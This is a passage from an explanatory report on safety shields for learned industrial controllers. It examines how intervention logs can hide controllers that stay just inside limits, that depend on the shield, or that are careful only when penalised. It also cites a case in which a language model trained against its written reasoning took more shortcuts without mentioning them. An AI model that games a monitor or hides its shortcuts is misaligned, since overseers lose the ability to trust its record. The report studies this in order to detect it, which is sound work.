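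Mohan and colleagues' design moves the shield and its backup controller to separate trusted hardware, which also times the main controller's program. The timing provides evidence of intrusion that doesn't depend on the plant's measurements. In a test on an inverted pendulum, the design detected intrusions that changed the running time by as little as 0.6 microseconds. Timing works for simple code with a predictable running time, but it would be harder to apply to a neural network on a general-purpose operating system, where the normal running time varies more.

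### A fallback for months

Forced reversion does less harm if the plant can run well without the learned controller, so the backup must work well over long periods, which some of the learned backups described earlier could not do. Al-Eryani adds that the backup must be able to act more strongly than the controller it replaces, or it cannot undo what that controller has done.

According to CISA guidance quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, operators should expect unreliable outside connections and intruders with some access to the control network during a conflict. The guidance calls for plans that allow safe isolated operation "for weeks to months". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells operators to prepare for up to three months of isolated operation.

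Isolation would cut the learned pump controller off from the electricity prices it uses, so the utility may have to revert to its conventional scheme even if the controller is sound. That scheme should be able to meet the town's demand through a dry summer using only local sensors. The utility also needs enough trained staff to run it, since isolation tends to bring back manual work.

ASD's ACSC (2026) guide to isolating vital systems recommends a graduated plan with triggers set in advance. In its example, a fictitious electricity company first disables remote access for off-site staff, and completely isolates its control systems only as a last step. The water utility could follow the same order. If it suspects false prices, it could block the price gateway and give the learned controller a fixed tariff that engineers have already tested. This would remove the attacker's influence while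 keeping the controller in use.

The guide also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan and regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only a few may miss shared dependencies. Each of the 40 stations might pass when tested alone but fail when all of them disconnect at once, if they rely on the same time server or the same two technicians.

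## Can a learned policy misbehave while keeping interventions rare?

The intervention record can also mislead when nobody has attacked the plant. Suppose the pumping station installs a retrained controller, and intervention episodes fall from 21 a week to none. If the log is complete, it supports exactly one statement. At every step t,

uₜ ∈ S(x̂ₜ),

which means that the proposed action uₜ was one of the actions S that the shield accepts, given the measurements x̂ₜ it received. If those measurements and the shield's model were correct, the tank also stayed within its limits. The statement covers only the states that the tank reached that week, and only the limits that the shield checks.

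### Harm inside the limits

The station's shield checks only the water level. Suppose the town draws a steady 5 m³ a minute and the tank is at 2.5 m. A good controller would hold the pump at 50 percent, but a bad one might change the speed every minute, cycling through 70, 50, 30 and 50 percent. Both deliver the same amount of water, and the bad controller moves the level by only 4 cm.

The difference shows up in the electricity bill. When a pump's flow is proportional to its speed, as it is here, its power rises with roughly the cube of the speed. The bad controller's average power, as a fraction of full power, is

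(0.7³ + 0.5³ + 0.3³ + 0.5³) / 4 = 0.155,

compared with 0.5³ = 0.125 at a steady 50 percent. It uses 24 percent more energy, and it wears out the pump and drive by changing their speed 1,440 times a day. Every one of its proposals passes the shield's check.

Another controller might fill the tank to 3.95 m and keep it there by matching the pump to the town's demand. With the town drawing 3 m³ a minute, the shield would pass every proposal with 0.03 m to spare. But if the drive failed and jumped to full speed while outflow was at its lowest, the water would reach the level switch in about 3.4 minutes, compared with 9.4 minutes from 3.0 m. And if the level sensor read 0.1 m too low, the real level would be 4.05 m, which is above the limit.

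The risk calculation used earlier for reversion would miss this, because with no episodes it predicts no overflows, even though this tank is closer to overflowing than before.

### Three explanations for a low count

The retrained controller may have learned safe behaviour, in which case it would keep the tank within its limits even without a shield. It may instead have learned to stay just inside the limit, like the controller that holds the tank at 3.95 m. Or it may be careful only when interventions are penalised.

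Researchers have trained simulated controllers that remained safe after the shield was removed, and others that settled at the safety limit. The evidence that some controllers operate safely only when interventions are penalised is indirect.

### What a penalty does to the count

Designers often discourage interventions by subtracting a penalty from the controller's reward. Markgraf and colleagues used

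penalty = w‖u − u′‖²,

the squared size of the correction multiplied by a weight w. They tried several weights on simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each setting. One task was to keep a pendulum upright, another was to run a building's battery and heat pump, and a third was to steer a robot around three obstacles. The table gives the average number of interventions for policies trained with A2C, an algorithm whose policies choose their actions partly at random. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is probably control steps per test episode, since the navigation figures stop at exactly 100.

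| Penalty weight w | Pendulum | Building energy | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170.0 | 17.5 | 56.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 12.6 | 66.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 97.4 |
| 1.0 | 50.8 | 4.7 | 100.0 |
| 2.0 | 38.7 | 2.2 | 100.0 |

The penalty worked as intended only in the building, where interventions fell steadily and the average return improved slightly, from −14.1 to −13.4. The penalty had lowered returns on the same task with a different training algorithm, as described earlier.

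For the pendulum, a light penalty almost eliminated interventions, but at a weight of 1.0 they rose again to an average of 51. The standard deviation was 80, so some of the trained controllers probably triggered the shield rarely, while others triggered it at most steps.

In the navigation task, every penalty increased the number of interventions. An obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal, so the best route ran close to the limit, and Markgraf and colleagues found it difficult to balance performance against safety. Engineers therefore can't assume that a heavier penalty will reduce the number of logged interventions or improve the controller.

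A second algorithm, TD3, gives a clearer example of policies performing much worse with an almost identical intervention log. Without a penalty, its pendulum policies averaged 0.01 interventions and a return of −11.5. With the heaviest penalty, they had no interventions, but their return was −45.5. Penalty deductions can't explain the lower return, because a policy with no interventions incurs none.

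The form of the penalty also affects what a policy learns to propose. Some designers penalise only the correction at the current step and ignore its effect on later steps. On the night when the pumping station's shield cut every speed above 70 percent to 70, a proposal of 80 percent would incur a penalty of 100, with w = 1 and speed in percentage points. A proposal of 71 would incur a penalty of 1, and a proposal of 70 would incur none, so this penalty would not train the policy to lower the speed to 65.

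Markgraf and colleagues point out that this kind of penalty can push proposed actions only as far as the edge of the safe set. A penalty that also counts future corrections can move them further inside. In the navigation task, however, policies trained with either penalty learned to propose actions at the edge, because the best actions for the task were usually outside the safe set.

Those policies still averaged 40 to 44 interventions with the current-step penalty, down from 82 without it. A controller could plausibly stay slightly further inside the limit and never trigger the shield, but the experiment did not produce such a controller.

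### When a penalty produces real safety

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, worked out when a controller trained behind a shield will be safe without it. In their method, when the shield intervenes, the backup takes over, and the controller receives a reward of −1 and can earn nothing more in that training episode.

In the simplest case, they prove that

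chance of failure without the shield ≤ chance of failure under the backup + ε.

Both chances give more weight to the near future. The term ε is the gap between the trained controller's score and the best possible score in this modified training problem. A well-trained controller is therefore almost as safe as the backup, even on its own.

The result requires a shield that never underestimates the danger of an action, blocks any action more dangerous than the backup's, and leaves the controller at least one acceptable action wherever it might intervene. Under that last condition, a controller with the best possible score never triggers the shield. Without it, a controller might do best by collecting rewards on the way to a state where an intervention is unavoidable, then accepting the penalty.

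With the station's correcting shield, the controller can always avoid an intervention by proposing a slower speed. If the shield instead switched to the backup whenever the tank reached 3.8 m, no proposal at that level could prevent the switch. A penalty for interventions would then teach the controller to stay below 3.8 m only if the penalty outweighed the rewards earned on the way there.

Wagener and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to run as fast as possible while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. With a shield that predicted the height only one action ahead, no training run broke the limit, but the trained policies were consistently unsafe without the shield. The likely reason is that the shield sometimes left no acceptable action, as with the car that is two feet from a wall and can no longer stop. Shields that planned several steps ahead produced policies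 that were consistently safe without them.

The proof is hard to apply to a real plant. Engineers can rarely calculate ε, because they don't know the best possible score, and the result assumes that the plant behaves as it did in training. Performance can also suffer, and the possible loss grows with the chance that the best policy would trigger the shield. This matters at the pumping station, where a controller that makes good use of cheap electricity triggers the shield about three times a day.

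### Controllers that depend on the shield

Training behind a shield can produce a controller that works well only while the shield is there. Three studies tested for this by running trained policies with and without their shields.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers for *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Some had to dock one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions, without approaching too fast. The researchers used ten random seeds for each setting and tested each final policy 100 times.

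*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used a simulated task in which a drone followed a figure-eight route that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. The researchers tested each policy from 100 starting points, and a perfect score was 250.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of the game Snake. The shield blocked moves that risked a collision, and in some training runs the controller also lost 100 points for each blocked move.

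| Task and measure | Training | Tested with the shield | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, success rate | Shield, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, success rate | Shield and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, success rate | Shield, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking, success rate | Shield and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Drone, score out of 250 | Shield and light penalty | 212.6 | 11.2 |
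| Drone, score out of 250 | Shield and penalty 100 times heavier | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | Shield, no penalty | 906 | 698 |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | Shield and penalty | 919 | 776 |

The shield can hide large differences between controllers. The two drone policies scored about the same with the shield, but the lightly penalised one was nearly useless without it. Each of the four docking results is an average over ten training runs, and Hamilton and colleagues found that chance partly determined whether a policy became dependent on the shield. Their penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out.

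The penalised 3D docking policies are the best example here of learned safe behaviour. Removing the shield barely changed their success rate or their overall score, which deducts points for speeding. The heavily penalised drone policy also scored well, but it was unsafe without the shield. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that every policy they tested broke the drone's limits once they removed the shield, although heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. The task encouraged violations because following the route closely meant leaving the permitted area.

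In Snake, controllers that lost 100 points for each blocked move still did not learn to avoid collisions as well as controllers trained without a shield. The researchers suggest this is because the penalty applied to moves that could lead to a collision later, whereas controllers without a shield learned from moves that led directly to one.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say a policy's dependence on its shield does not matter if the shield will always be present, and some designers now plan for a permanent shield. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) trains a walking robot's navigation policy through its safety filter and keeps the same filter active afterwards. During training, the policy learns exactly how the filter would change each action. When Cinun and Hu replaced that information with a crude approximation, the success rate in the least familiar simulated surroundings fell from 61.4 to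 6.2 percent.

If the shield at a pumping station fails, a dependent controller is likely to let the water reach the level switch in a larger share of its episodes than an independent one. A dependent controller with one episode a day could therefore be more dangerous than an independent one with three. The dependent controller may also cope badly when engineers retune the shield it trained with.

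### Behaving differently when interventions carry a cost

These experiments compare controllers trained under different penalties. None shows a single controller that acts carefully only when an intervention would be penalised, though ordinary training could produce one by accident.

Suppose the station's engineers apply a penalty for interventions only during staffed hours, because they want fewer alerts then, and the controller receives the time of day as an input. Training would then reward caution only by day. The total number of interventions would fall, and a manager might conclude that the controller had become safer, although its night-time proposals had not changed.

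*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a language model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. This is only an analogy, because a pump controller writes no reasoning. But training on shield interventions, like training on written reasoning, acts on a signal that people rely on as a warning.

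### Keeping the record out of training and selection

The most direct safeguard is to keep the live intervention log out of the controller's reward. Engineers can still penalise interventions in a simulator, and the docking results suggest this is often worthwhile. They should record the penalty's form and weight with the controller version, because a low intervention count from a heavily penalised controller is weaker evidence of safety than the same count from one trained without a penalty.

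Choosing between controllers by their intervention counts causes a similar problem, even if the count never enters the reward. Suppose engineers test ten equally good controllers for a week each, each with a true average of 21 episodes a week. By chance alone, the lowest count will be about 14. If the engineers install that controller and use its test week as the baseline, its normal rate will later look like a 50 percent rise. They should choose on other grounds, such as energy use and safety in simulation, and measure the baseline afterwards.

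With this safeguard, the station gives up a readily available training signal from the real plant and may end up with a controller that triggers the shield more often. The safeguard also can't completely remove the influence of interventions on the controller. The shield changes what the pump does and therefore the reward the controller receives, so a controller that trains on live data can learn to avoid interventions without an explicit penalty. People respond to the count as well, much as a count of reactor scrams can discourage operators from starting one. An engineer whose manager praises stations with few interventions may favour a controller that rarely triggers the shield, even without writing a penalty.

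### Tracking margins and outcomes

Margins can show whether a controller is staying just inside the limit. The controller that holds the tank at 3.95 m would trigger no interventions, but its logged margin would be about 0.03 m every minute. A controller that stays well below the limit would rarely have a margin that small. The station could track the share of proposals that pass with less than 0.05 m to spare, alongside the number of episodes.

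Detecting other harms requires measures that the shield doesn't use. Engineers could detect the controller that keeps changing the pump's speed from its energy use per cubic metre or its number of speed changes a day. They should compare both with their values in periods of similar demand, since pumping faster at a busy time also takes more energy per cubic metre.

More measures bring more false alarms. If the utility tracks five measures at each of its 40 stations, and each detector has one false alarm in 1,024 days on average, engineers will get about 71 a year, instead of 14 with one measure. A small margin can also be the right choice on a night when electricity is cheap. And because the margin comes from the same level sensor and model as the shield's decision, a false reading makes both look normal. Energy meters avoid that weakness, but they can't show how close the tank came to overflowing.

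If engineers later reward the controller for larger margins, the margin becomes as unreliable a sign of misbehaviour as the intervention count. Engineers should therefore keep at least one measure out of both training and selection.

### Challenge tests

Engineers can find out whether a controller depends on its shield by testing a copy in a simulator with the shield switched off. They should never do this on the real plant. The tests should start from logged states in which the tank was near its limit, and add conditions the controller rarely meets, such as very low demand while electricity is cheap. The engineers then count how often the tank exceeds its limit and measure by how much.

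If 300 varied runs produce no violation, the engineers can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate under those test conditions is below 1 percent. That bound is far too weak to justify removing the shield, but a test of this size would reveal dependence on the shield as large as that seen in the docking and drone experiments. A controller that fails the test may still be fit for service, since its designers may have intended it always to have a shield. The engineers should compare it with the version already in use and, if it does worse, recalculate the risk from a shield failure.

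Engineers can use the same simulator to check for behaviour that depends on the penalty. They can present identical tank levels, demand and prices at different times of day, or with and without an input that marks a test, and compare the speeds the controller proposes. A difference that the controller's job does not explain needs investigation. Leaving such inputs out is safer still, unless the controller needs them.

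A simulator for a water tank is easy to build, but one for a chemical reactor might take months, and someone would have to update it as the equipment aged. The tests can also miss a problem if the simulator omits the relevant condition, or if the controller responds to an input that nobody thought to vary.

### Investigating unexplained falls

A fall in interventions needs explaining as much as a rise does, and the detectors for unusual silence described earlier can flag one within days. The engineers would first confirm that the shield still works and that nobody has loosened it. They would then compare margins, energy use and speed changes before and after the fall. If interventions disappeared after a retraining while the tank spent four more hours a day above 3.9 m, the new controller probably runs the tank just inside the limit.

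Most such investigations will find a harmless cause, because successful retraining also reduces interventions. They will still take staff time, so the utility might reasonably limit the full set of checks to falls in interventions that follow a change of controller or that nobody can explain within a few days.

If a controller rarely triggers the shield from its first day, engineers have no earlier intervention rate to compare with. For a new installation, they can get a provisional expected rate by simulating the controller and shield together on the past year's demand and prices. If the simulation produces three intervention episodes a day and the real station records none, they should find out why before treating the lack of interventions as a success.
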